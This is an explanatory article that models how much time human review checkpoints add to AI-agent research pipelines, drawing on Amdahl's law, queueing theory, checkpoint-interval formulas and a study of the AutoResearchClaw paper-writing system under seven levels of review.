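# Human review checkpoints in automated research pipelines and their cost

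## What a review checkpoint is and what it costs

In automated research, AI systems carry out most of the steps, such as reading the literature, writing and running code, analysing the data and drafting the report. People usually keep some control by reading or approving the work at set points, called review checkpoints. Each checkpoint takes time, and because the AI systems are fast, human review can take longer in total than all the other steps combined.

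Suppose a team wants to know whether removing duplicate documents from its training data makes a small language model better at arithmetic. When people do all the work, the project takes 100 working hours: 15 to read earlier studies and settle on an idea, 10 to design the experiment, 30 to write the code, 20 to run it and fix what breaks, 15 to analyse the results and 10 to write the report. A sequence of stages that turns a question into a result is called a pipeline. The team then hands the stages to agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks with many steps. The agents finish in 5 hours. This is the machine time, and it includes the time needed to train the model. In a laboratory, it would also include the time needed for robots to mix samples and for cells to grow.

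The team's lead does not want the agents to spend the computing budget on a badly designed experiment, so they have to stop after the design stage until she approves the design. This is a review checkpoint, a planned point at which a person examines the work and approves, changes or stops it. It is a blocking checkpoint because the agents can't continue until she answers. At a non-blocking checkpoint, they would continue and undo their work if she objected. Reading the design takes her half an hour (hands-on time), but it arrives while she is in meetings and she doesn't open it for four hours (waiting time). Together they delay the project by 4.5 hours, nearly as long as the agents need for all six stages.

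The whole delay is added to the project's length only because the later stages depend on her answer. If she also reads the agents' summary of the literature while they work on the design, that reading adds nothing to the total. Only delays on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, lengthen the project. Wang (2026) points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that a faster chip design tool may also save no time if its output was already ready before a mandatory review slot. For example, if a committee meets only on Thursdays, it will approve a design on Thursday whether the agents finished it on Monday or Wednesday.

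### From Amdahl's law to a formula for checkpoints

The general principle comes from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967) argued against the view that the future of computing lay in connecting many processors. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs managed data, and these seemed to need to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. The remaining sequential work would limit any parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors shared the rest.

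Amdahl's paper has no equations. The formula that now carries his name came later:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here speedup is the old duration divided by the new one, f is the share of the old duration that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. As s grows, the speedup approaches a limit of 1/(1 − f). In Wang's example, a design tool works 20 times faster on a stage that took 20% of the time, which makes the whole job 1.235 times faster. An infinitely fast tool would raise that only to 1.25. The biologist Blekhman gives a similar example in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

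In both examples the slow part was there all along. Review checkpoints are often new: nobody stopped to approve the design when the same three people designed the experiment and ran it. So the checkpoints have to enter the formula as an addition. Let the project take people H hours, let machines do the same work s times faster, and let the pipeline contain k blocking checkpoints on the critical path, each costing c hours. The machine time is H/s, the reviews take kc, and

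speedup = H / (H/s + kc)

Two thresholds follow. Without checkpoints the speedup is s. It falls to half of that when the denominator doubles, which happens when kc equals the machine time H/s. And it falls to 1, so that automation has gained nothing, when the denominator reaches H. Solving for k gives

k = H(1 − 1/s) / c

Beyond that number the automated project takes longer than the people did.

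In the example, H is 100, s is 20 and c is 4.5. Five hours of review, slightly more than one checkpoint, cuts the speedup in half. One checkpoint reduces the speedup to 10.5, five reduce it to 3.6, and about 21 eliminate it.

Faster agents help little when a project has several checkpoints. If s is 200, the agents need only half an hour, and the project goes 200 times faster without review but 20 times faster with one checkpoint. With five checkpoints the speedup is 4.3, compared with 3.6 for the slower agents, so making the agents ten times faster speeds up the project by only about a fifth. The break-even number of checkpoints rises from 21 to 22. For large s it approaches H/c, the length of the old project divided by the delay per checkpoint, which does not depend on the agents' speed.

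| Blocking checkpoints (k) | s = 20, c = 4.5 | s = 200, c = 4.5 | s = 20, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 21 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 6.5 |

*Speedup of a project that takes people 100 hours.*

Checkpoints lengthen a project by a smaller proportion when the machine time is long. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) models a three-year biomedical project in which three months are taken up by biological processes that nobody can speed up. Even if AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and the remaining laboratory work 25 times faster, the project still takes 3.6 months, so s for the whole project is only 10. Five checkpoints of 4.5 hours would add less than 4% to that, whereas they make the 5-hour project more than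 five times as long.

Checkpoints don't take up a smaller share of the time in a longer project either, if their number grows with the project's length, and there is some reason to think it does. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a task as a chain of steps, each of which the agent has the same probability of getting right. At 99% per step, the agent gets a whole chain of 100 steps right only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80% or more, a person has to check every 22 steps, or every 223 if the agent is right 99.9% of the time per step. Better agents can go longer between checks, but for any given agent the number of checks is proportional to the length of the task. H then cancels out of the speedup formula. With one 4.5-hour checkpoint for every 20 hours of former human work, the speedup is 3.6 whether the project used to take 100 hours or 10,000.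 The model is deliberately simple, and Liang names the assumptions it depends on, including that a person has to inspect the output. Automated tests can take over part of that work.

### Waiting time and hands-on time

Most of the 4.5 hours in the example is waiting. If the lead opened every design as soon as it arrived, she would do the same amount of reading, but c would fall to half an hour. Ten checkpoints would then still leave a speedup of 10, and the break-even number of checkpoints would rise from 21 to 190.

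Journal peer review, the best-documented review process in science, shows the same pattern in an extreme form, with waits far longer than the reviewing itself. Huisman and Smits (2017), in *Duration and quality of the peer review process*, analysed 3,500 journal submission experiences that authors had reported to a website. The sample is broad but not representative. Writing a review takes a referee perhaps 4 to 8 hours. *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey of reviewers, found about 4 hours for a first review, the low end of that range, and 2 hours for reviewing a revised paper. In Huisman and Smits's sample, authors waited 13 weeks on average for a first response, and accepted papers spent a total of 17 weeks with the journal. Eight hours is about 1.5% of the working time in 13 weeks.

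Authors also face delays when no referee is involved. Huisman and Smits found that when editors rejected a paper without review, authors waited an average of 12 days for the decision, even though editors often need to read only the abstract to make it. In one case out of six, authors waited more than four weeks.

Peer review is a poor guide to the size of c inside a company or laboratory, where the reviewer works nearby and the employer pays for the review. As with peer review, though, an organisation can often cut the delay without cutting the scrutiny. Blekhman describes a drug-discovery startup, Capable, that announced a laboratory able to go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The company obtained approval for its animal protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. The approval still takes place, but individual experiments no longer wait for it. Keeping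 veterinarians on standby means paying them for hours when they have nothing to do. Most organisations instead have one reviewer serve many projects, which lengthens the wait.

Because checkpoints involve waiting, H and c should also both be measured in working hours or both in calendar time. A hundred working hours take up two and a half calendar weeks. Agents keep running after working hours, so work that they finish at six in the evening waits 15 hours for a reviewer who arrives at nine. Anyone who counts all 15 hours must also count the nights and weekends of the old process.

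### The choice of baseline

The formula so far compares a pipeline that has reviews with an old process that had none. Often the old process had them as well. A supervisor approved the design, or an ethics board considered the application, and the 100 hours simply leave that time out. If all k reviews took place before at the same cost, they belong on both sides of the division:

speedup = (H + kc) / (H/s + kc)

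This is Amdahl's law in its original form, with the reviews as the part that does not get faster. The speedup can never fall below 1, because the old process now includes the same reviews that slow down the new one. However fast the machines are, it stays below 1 + H/(kc). In the 100-hour example with five checkpoints, the speedup is 4.5, compared with 3.6 under the first formula, and the upper limit is 5.4. At 21 checkpoints, the first formula gives no gain, while this one gives a speedup of almost 2.

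Which formula applies depends on whether the old process already included the reviews. Reviews that the law or the journal always required belong in both the numerator and the denominator, but reviews that people added because they do not trust the agents belong only in the denominator. A project may well have both kinds.

The difference can decide whether a project looks faster at all. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite BioResearcher, an AI system that completes a cycle of computational biology, from literature search to computer experiment, in about 8 hours, where people need 7 to 14 weeks. They put the gain at 150 to 300 times, counting all 168 hours of every week; with 40-hour weeks it would be 35 to 70 times. If a project of this kind also needed ethics approval, it would have to wait for that too, and the same paper cites average durations of 50 to 138 days. An automated project that waited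 50 days would save no time compared with people who took seven weeks and needed no approval, but it would be about twice as fast as people who took seven weeks and then waited the same 50 days. Wang therefore asks anyone who reports such a time to state whether it includes setup, writing the specification, queueing and human review.

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations set tasks from their own work, and other professionals compare AI models' results with those of human experts. On the 220 tasks with published prompts, an expert needed 404 minutes on average, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, was 90 times faster. However, an expert took 109 minutes to review a result, and rated GPT-5's work better than the human work only 39% of the time. If the expert reviews one attempt and does the whole task by hand if it falls short,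 the speedup is 1.12. If the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts, the speedup is 1.39. The older GPT-4o was 327 times faster than the experts but won only 12.5% of the comparisons. With one attempt and one review, its speedup was 0.87, which means the experts would have finished sooner without it.

Those figures combine the time spent on review with the time spent on rework after a rejection. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) separates them. However good the model is, the speedup cannot exceed the unaided time divided by the total time spent instructing the model, waiting for it and checking its output. For GPT-5 on these tasks that limit is 3.6, and a perfect model that responded instantly would reach only 3.7. Later models will have raised the speedup from 1.12 towards the limit, but they raise the limit itself only if review gets quicker. The study uses the 109 minutes that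 graders took to judge the work as an estimate of review time, but a colleague who reviews the same kind of output every day may well be faster.

Patwardhan and colleagues state that they left review of the human experts' work out of their baseline, although such review is common. If a supervisor had spent the same 109 minutes reviewing each piece of work a person produced, including the tasks redone by hand, the speedup would rise from 1.12 to 1.20. The change is small because most of the lost speed in this case came from redoing rejected work.

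The ratio of 109 to 404 matters more than either number. *The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI in regulated firms, uses this ratio to judge whether a tool is worth having. Its favourable case is extracting fields from documents, where checking takes far less effort than producing, so the tool is worth having even if somebody reviews every output. When the work is mostly judgement, checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, and full review uses up the gain. Research has stages of both kinds. Comparing a table with the data behind it is quick, while deciding whether an experiment answers its intended question can take as long as designing the experiment.

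### When a checkpoint pays

The delay has to be set against the errors that the reviewer stops. A checkpoint pays when

p × d × M > C

where p is the chance that the work contains an error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches an error that is there, M is what it costs to miss it (over and above the cost of fixing it on the spot), and C is the cost of the check. M and C have to be in the same unit, be it hours of delay, hours of labour or money.

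Suppose the agents' experimental design has a serious flaw 30% of the time and the lead spots half of the flaws. If a missed flaw only means that the agents have to run the project again, the time lost to it (M) is about 5 hours, so the expected benefit of a check is 0.75 hours and a 4.5-hour delay isn't worth it. If a missed flaw means that a wrong result is released and wastes 100 hours of other people's time, the expected benefit is 15 hours and the check is well worth the delay. Fast agents shorten rework, which lowers the value of any check whose only purpose is to prevent rework, but they don't reduce the harm from an error that leaves the project.

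M is usually the hardest number to obtain, so Lijo suggests reporting the value of M at which the decision changes and letting readers judge whether their own M is above or below it. In the example, that value is 4.5 divided by 0.15, or 30 hours.

The error rate above which checking is worthwhile varies widely with M. In an illustration by Lijo, a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find a defect, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed defect loses 10 hours. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 0.85% of drafts are defective. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) reports a measured threshold of about 39%. Its reviewer was an AI agent that examined proposed code changes before the automated tests ran, adding 5.6 seconds to each sound change and saving 8.8 seconds on each faulty one. The threshold is high because the tests ran after the review anyway,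 so a missed fault wasted only a few seconds of testing. A human check before a reliable automatic one also saves only testing time, but adds a much longer delay.

In some settings, checkpoints shorten a project. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The agents made predetermined mistakes, and a mistake at one step spoiled the steps after it. In one condition, people checked only at the end. If something was wrong, they had to search the whole record for the first error, correct it and wait while the agent redid everything from there. In the other, they checked at intermediate points selected using a model of the time these steps take. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. However, the participants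 were already at the screen, so a check took hands-on time but added no waiting. The study also compared one late review only with several earlier ones, not with having no review at all.

Someone who wants to drop a checkpoint needs to know p, and showing that p is low takes many audits. In the illustration with the 0.85% threshold, Lijo calculates that 352 audited drafts in a row would have to be free of defects to give 95% confidence that the true rate is below the threshold. The chance of catching an error, d, can also depend on what the reviewer is told about the error rate. Lijo tested this with an AI model that reviewed short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

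## How splitting the work and queuing for reviewers change the cost

People who review a project in pieces can catch an error before the agents build on it, but they have to do more reviews. In the earlier example, each review by the team's lead takes 4.5 hours, including four hours of waiting. The total delay is 4.5 hours if she reads only the finished project, and 22.5 hours if she approves each of five stages before the next one starts. In a chain of n stages, one blocking review per stage adds a total delay of nc, where c is the delay from each review.

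When the pieces of work are independent, their review delays can overlap. Suppose the agents test the same idea on five datasets, finish all five experiments at about the same time and send each to a different reviewer. The project then loses about 4.5 hours, the same as for a single review. If the lead reads all five herself, she starts after four hours and reads for another two and a half, so the project loses 6.5 hours. Somebody may also have to review how the five results fit together, which adds another c because it can only happen after the individual reviews.

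With five reviewers, the delay stays close to c only if they all take about the same time, because the project waits for the slowest. If waiting times average four hours but follow an exponential distribution, with many short waits and a few very long ones, the longest of five waits averages about nine hours.

Parallel reviews also don't save any hands-on time. Smaller pieces are quicker to read, but the reviewer has to recall what the project is about each time. If recalling it takes 10 minutes of a 30-minute review, splitting the project into five pieces raises the total hands-on time from 30 minutes to 70.

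Waiting for a reviewer lengthens each project, but it need not reduce throughput, the number of projects finished per day, because the agents can work on another project in the meantime if there is one worth doing. Reviewers' hands-on time does limit throughput. If a reviewer can do 10 reviews a day and every project needs five, she can't handle more than two projects a day, however long each one takes.

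### Waiting when reviewers are busy

A team that pushes its throughput towards that limit pays for it in waiting time. The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer and work that arrives at random. The average time from the arrival of a piece of work to the end of its review is

c = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With a capacity of 10 reviews a day, c is 0.2 days if 5 pieces arrive per day, 1 day if 9 arrive and 2 days if 9.5 arrive. When several pieces arrive together, a reviewer who is busy half the time soon catches up, but one who is busy 95% of the time has little free time to do so, and the backlog lasts. If 11 pieces arrive per day, the backlog grows by one piece a day indefinitely.

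Adding agents without adding reviewers therefore raises c. The table applies this to the project that takes people 100 hours and agents 5 hours, with five blocking checkpoints and eight-hour workdays.

| Reviews requested per day | Delay per checkpoint (c) | Projects finished per day | Speedup of each project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| 9 | 1 day | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 1.9 | 1.2 |

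*One reviewer with a capacity of 10 reviews a day.*

Between the last two rows, the team finishes about 6% more projects, and each one takes nearly twice as long.

The model assumes that pieces arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution, and that the reviewer is always available. Agents that finish overnight violate the first assumption because their work arrives together at nine in the morning, so it waits longer than the formula predicts. A fixed number of projects also violates the first assumption, but it makes waits shorter than predicted. Agents waiting at a blocking checkpoint send no new work, so the queue can never be longer than the number of projects in progress.

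Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows any distribution of review times:

waiting time = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use, and v is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. When v = 1, adding the average review time to the wait gives the simple formula again. If all reviews take equally long, v is 0 and the wait is half as long as when v = 1.

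AI can increase the variation in task times. In a numerical example by Bartolucci and Vivo, a person takes one hour on average to do a task by hand. With an AI draft, the person spends half an hour on review, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and later takes over two hours to repair. The average falls to 0.85 hours, while v rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours, tasks wait 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without it, and the longer wait cancels the time saved on the task itself. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the team working by hand is then so close to capacity that any reduction in the average shortens the wait considerably. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real team.

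Rejected work also makes the queue longer. Suppose a reviewer can do ten reviews a day. If she sends back a fifth of what she reads and the revised versions return to her, eight new pieces a day are enough to require all ten reviews.

Long queues may also make the reviews worse. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so Bartolucci and Vivo find that a reviewer who takes this delay into account will check fewer drafts as the queue grows. In one of their calculations, when risky drafts become more common, the reviewer starts letting through any draft with less than a 33% chance of an error, up from 11%. The chance of catching an error, d, then falls as errors become more frequent.

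A second reviewer helps more if both take work from the same queue. When 19 pieces a day reach two reviewers who can each do 10, the average time to get through review is 2 days with separate queues and just over 1 day with a shared one. A shared queue requires that either reviewer can judge any piece, which is often untrue of specialised research. An organisation with no second reviewer can cap the hours spent on review, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that this protects the reviewer while the queue can still grow. To keep the backlog bounded, the organisation also has to limit how much work it takes on, for example by starting a new project only when an old one is finished.

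### How often to check a long run

Agents may work for days on a single task, and somebody has to decide how often to look at what they have done. Let t be the number of machine hours between checks. Each check delays the work by c hours, so checking costs c/t per machine hour. Suppose that errors arise at a rate of e per machine hour and that everything the agents do after an error is worthless. An error is equally likely to arise at any point between two checks, so on average it wastes half an interval. Together,

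overhead per machine hour = c/t + et/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when c/t² = e/2, which gives

t = √(2c/e)

With one error per 100 machine hours, the best interval between checks is 30 hours if the delay c is 4.5 hours, and the overhead is 30%. If c is 0.5 hours, the best interval is 10 hours and the overhead is 10%. Cutting the delay to a ninth therefore reduces the overhead to a third, even with checks three times as often. The exact interval matters much less. With c at 4.5 hours, halving the interval to 15 hours or doubling it to 60 raises the overhead from 30% to 37.5%.

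More reliable agents can go longer between checks. If errors become ten times rarer, the interval that minimizes lost time grows only about threefold. In Liang's model the interval grew tenfold because it was chosen to keep the chance of an error-free stretch fixed.

The formula comes from computing, where a "checkpoint" is a saved copy of a program's state, used to restart the program after a crash. Young (1974) derived it in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* to replace rules of thumb. He applied it to an IBM 360/50 installation where a job ran for 14.72 hours on average before failing. Saving the state took 15 seconds, so the best interval between saves was about 21 minutes.

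*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) shows that the approximation that a failure wastes half an interval on average holds only if the interval is much shorter than the time between failures. In Daly's simulations, with saves that took five minutes, the simple model worked well with 24 hours between failures, began to break down at 6 hours and failed entirely at 15 minutes. Fast agents can also make errors too frequent for the model to be reliable. If they work ten times faster and make as many errors per task, errors arise every 10 machine hours instead of every 100. For c = 4.5, the formula then gives an interval of 9.5 hours, which is too close to 10 to trust.

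Young assumed that operators notice a failure at once, but an error in an experiment can go unnoticed until somebody looks for it. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) studied hidden errors, such as flipped bits in memory, in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*. They proved that late discovery increases the time lost to each error but leaves the best interval unchanged, provided that operators can tell when the error arose and still have a copy from before it. If a reviewer can't tell, the agents have to return to the last approved version and redo the whole interval. The overhead becomes c/t + et, and the best interval shrinks to √(c/e), or 21 hours for c = 4.5 and 7 hours for c = 0.5.

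The largest difference is that reviewers miss errors. If a reviewer has a chance d of catching an error at each check, it takes 1/d checks on average to find it, and the agents keep building on it in the meantime. The best interval is then

t = √(2c / (e(2/d − 1)))

If a reviewer catches only half of the errors, the best interval between checks falls from 30 hours to 17, and the overhead rises from 30% to 52%. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that each check has an independent chance of catching an error. Someone who overlooked a flaw for lack of knowledge will probably overlook it again, and checking more often then only takes more time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about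 the particular fault. An error that survives the last check can also do harm outside the project that cannot be measured in machine time, and Young's formula does not account for it.

The delay c isn't a constant either. Reading time grows in proportion to the interval t, so it adds the same amount to every machine hour and doesn't affect the best interval. Only the fixed part of the delay does, mainly the waiting and the time the reviewer needs to recall the project. The queue is a more serious complication. If every team in a laboratory decides to check three times as often, a reviewer who can handle 10 requests a day and used to receive three will receive nine, and c will rise from about 0.14 days to a full day, even though each team's calculation was correct for the old value of c.

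### Where to put inspections

The interval formula spaces checks evenly because it assumes that errors are equally likely at every moment. But the stages of a research pipeline differ in how often they go wrong and in how much work depends on them. Operations researchers have studied a similar problem in serial production lines since the 1960s.

Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, looked for the plan with the lowest total cost of inspection and scrap, varying both where inspections take place and what share of items is inspected. They proved that the cheapest plan lies at an extreme point of the set of possible plans. This leaves relatively few plans to compare, and dynamic programming, which solves the problem one stage at a time, finds the best of them. Britney (1972), in *Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems*, showed that for more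 complicated production networks, under a broad class of cost functions, the best plan inspects either everything or nothing at each station.

In the simplest case, costs and benefits are both proportional to the number of items inspected. If one item is worth inspecting, so is the next one like it, so the best plan inspects either all the items at a stage or none. With two options per stage, a six-stage research pipeline has 2⁶ = 64 possible plans, few enough to calculate the cost of each. A line with 21 stations has more than two million, and Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011) developed a shortcut for such cases in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*.

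Inspecting after every stage minimizes scrap and rework but has the highest inspection cost, while a single inspection at the end is cheap unless it finds a defect from the first stage. *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) describes the task as finding a balance between the two. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies in discrete-part manufacturing processes* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) notes that inspecting unfinished products also makes it easier to find the cause of a defect.

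In a research pipeline, this favours a check just before an expensive stage. The lead's 4.5-hour review of the experimental design breaks even when a missed flaw would waste 30 hours. Before a 40-hour experiment, the same review prevents an average of 6 hours of wasted work. A check after the experiment would save none of the 40 hours.

The factory results rest on assumptions that fit research less well. Lindsay and Bishop assumed a constant, known defect rate and inspectors who never err. More than half of the 58 papers on inspection that Mandroli and colleagues surveyed also assumed perfect inspection, which Rezaei-Malek and colleagues call unrealistic. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (Eppen and Hurst, 1974) allowed for mistakes and found that the best policy usually, but not always, still has a single range of conditions in which to inspect.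 *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems* (Ballou and Pazer, 1982) distinguished inspectors with a steady error rate from those whose performance varies at random. A research team may run a given kind of experiment only a few times, so it has less data for estimating such rates than a factory that makes thousands of identical parts.

Most of these models also minimise monetary cost and treat inspection time as an expense. Shetwan and colleagues found only one optimisation paper that limited the time available for inspection, although they note that long inspections strain capacity and may cause more inspection errors. The models are therefore more useful for deciding where to put checks than for deciding how many a fast pipeline can accommodate.

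### Ways to avoid stopping the work

A team can also keep a checkpoint and change how it works. At a non-blocking checkpoint, the project loses no time if the reviewer approves. If she objects, it loses the c hours of work done in the meantime plus the time u needed to undo that work. With a chance q that she objects, a non-blocking review saves time if

q(c + u) < c

In the design example, the chance that the design is flawed and she notices, q, is 0.15. Letting the agents continue saves time unless undoing their work takes more than 25 hours. It doesn't help when the next step can't be undone, such as publishing a result or using up a rare sample. The team also still pays for any discarded computation. The time saved can't exceed the machine time that remains, because agents with two hours of work left will finish it and then wait for her.

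Large computing systems save their state in a similar way. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), a save takes several minutes in the background but holds up the computation for only a few seconds, and only those seconds belong in Young's formula. Likewise, c should include only the time the agents are stopped.

The agents must also keep a copy of their work from before every decision still awaiting review. Aupy and colleagues calculated what happens if a computer keeps only its last three saved states. In a ten-day run with saves that took 10 minutes, the risk that an error had spoiled all three before it was detected was 1 in 2,617. When saves took 1 minute, the best interval between them was much shorter, so the three copies covered less time and the risk rose to 1 in 2.

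With batching, a reviewer reads several pieces in one sitting and recalls the background only once. The pieces that are ready first have to wait for the others, so batching shortens the average delay only if the reviewer is busy and recalling the background takes up much of each review. For example, if a reviewer who can review 10 pieces a day spends half of each review recalling the background, reading the pieces in pairs takes a quarter less of her time. Including the wait for the second piece, the average delay falls from 2 days to about 0.6 if 9.5 pieces arrive per day, but rises from 0.2 days to about 0.3 if 5 arrive.

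With sampling, the reviewer checks only a fraction of the work and the rest goes ahead without delay. If 20 pieces arrive a day and she can review 10, checking one in four brings c down to 0.2 days, but three quarters of the errors she would have caught get through. By the all-or-nothing argument, sampling is the wrong choice for pieces that are each worth checking, unless there aren't enough reviewers. It saves time without a net loss when the expected loss a check prevents, p × d × M, is less than the check's cost, C. The team still needs some checks to notice if the error rate p rises. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends also measuring d, by adding known errors to the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload.

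Pipelines can also send work to a reviewer only when there is a sign of trouble. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes systems in which an agent asks for help when it is uncertain, or a coordinating program calls in a person when behaviour is unusual or costs rise. If such a trigger selects a share f of the work, containing a fraction r of the errors, it saves (1 − f)C per piece compared with reviewing everything and gives up (1 − r) × p × d × M. When a missed design flaw wastes 100 hours of other people's time, a trigger that selects 40% of the designs is better than full review only if those designs include at least 82% of the flawed ones. If r is no larger than f, the trigger does no better than random sampling.

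How well an agent's uncertainty matches its actual errors can affect the amount of human review it needs more than small differences in accuracy do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

A more sensitive trigger catches more errors but also sends more work to the reviewers, and *Agent-Native Applications* warns that too many requests make reviews worse as well as slower. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, therefore sets the trigger and the number of reviewers together. It also compares the expected wait for a review with the time in which an action can still be undone. If a reviewer who can handle 10 requests a day receives nine, each answer takes a day on average. That is too late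 for an action that becomes irreversible after an hour, unless the agent stops and waits.

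## An automated paper-writing system tested at seven levels of human review

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how the amount of human review affects an automated research system of the same name, which turns a research idea into a finished paper. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics under seven review regimes, from no human input to an intervention at each of its 23 stages. Advice at six stages produced the largest number of acceptable papers. Intervening at all 23 stages produced no more acceptable papers than intervening at three.

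### The pipeline and the seven regimes

The first eight stages search the literature and form hypotheses. The next seven design the experiment, write and run the code, and analyse the results. The last eight write the paper and check it. An early prototype had only 12 stages and did worse, because a single stage had to find papers, select the relevant ones and extract their findings. Versions with more than 30 stages spent too much effort rebuilding the context at each step, much as a human reviewer has to recall a project before every review.

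The pipeline also has automatic checks. Three agents with different roles criticise the hypotheses, and another three criticise the results. If the code fails, the system tries to repair it, and if the whole approach looks flawed, it goes back to the hypotheses. A program records every number that the experiments produce and rejects a draft whose abstract or results section contains any other number. If there are no usable results, the pipeline stops at stage 17 without drafting a paper.

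Human input is added to these checks. In the Gate-Only regime, people give input on the selection of literature (stage 5), the experimental design (stage 9) and the final quality check (stage 20). CoPilot adds input on the hypotheses (stage 8), the analysis of results (stage 14) and the draft (stage 17). Two other regimes each use half of CoPilot's stages, one the first three and the other the last three. In Thorough, people intervene at the end of each of eight phases, and in Step-by-Step they intervene at every stage, usually with a simple approval.

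The human input consisted of scripted expert interventions, with no live reviewer, and every regime that covered a stage received the same script there. Liu and colleagues do not report who wrote the scripts, how long that took, or whether the writers had already watched the agents fail on these topics. For one topic, the script advised cutting a design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, so its writer had probably seen that design or a similar one. The experiment measured the burden of review only by the number of interventions, not by anyone's hands-on or waiting time.

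### Accepted papers and interventions

| Regime | Stages with human input | Interventions per run | Valid papers | Mean quality (1–10) | Accepted share of valid papers | Accepted papers per ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | none | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 5, 9, 20 | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| CoPilot | 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20 | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | ends of eight phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
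| Step-by-Step | all 23 | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |
| Early-only | 5, 8, 9 | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Late-only | 14, 17, 20 | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |

*Results of Liu and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the two columns for valid and accepted papers.*

"Accepted" means a quality score of at least 5 out of 10. No journal or conference was involved. The acceptance rates leave out runs that failed to produce a valid paper, so the last column is the fairer comparison. CoPilot's 87.5%, for example, is seven of the eight valid papers it produced from ten topics.

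Over ten topics, Gate-Only needs 30 interventions and yields three more accepted papers than full automation, or 10 interventions per extra paper. CoPilot needs 12 per extra paper, the early-only and late-only regimes 30 each, Step-by-Step about 77, and Thorough 80. Moving from Gate-Only to CoPilot takes 30 more interventions and yields two more papers, or 15 interventions for each. All these figures are approximate. Eleven of the 13 invalid runs stopped at stage 17, so they never reached the later interventions.

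The mean quality scores also leave out failed runs. If a failed run counts as zero, CoPilot's average falls to 5.8, while Step-by-Step stays at 5.19 because all of its runs produced a paper. The gap shrinks from about 2.1 points to 0.6. The larger gap matters more to someone who can discard a failed run and start another topic, and the smaller one to someone who needs a paper on a particular topic.

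Rerunning the system is an alternative to having a person review its work. A run costs $3 to $15 in model usage. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran the fully automatic version three times on each of ten topics and kept the best result. Every topic yielded a paper, but only three of the papers reached the acceptance score. If every run had an independent 20% chance of success, about five would have reached it. The agents seem to fail every time on some topics, and a person's advice may help more there than another attempt.

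### What the interventions would cost in time

According to AutoResearchClaw's user manual, the *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide*, a run typically takes 30 to 60 minutes of human time and 2 to 4 hours of machine time. These are the developers' general estimates and do not come from the experiment. If they hold for CoPilot, ten runs take 5 to 10 hours of a reviewer's time and yield five extra accepted papers, so each extra paper takes one to two hours of human work.

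Waiting for reviewers could add far more time. In an example in AutoResearchClaw's guide, an overnight run stops at 18:42 for approval of the hypotheses and waits until morning. By default, the system waits up to 24 hours for an answer. If each of CoPilot's six checkpoints had a four-hour wait, as in the earlier example, a 3-hour run would take nearly 28 hours.

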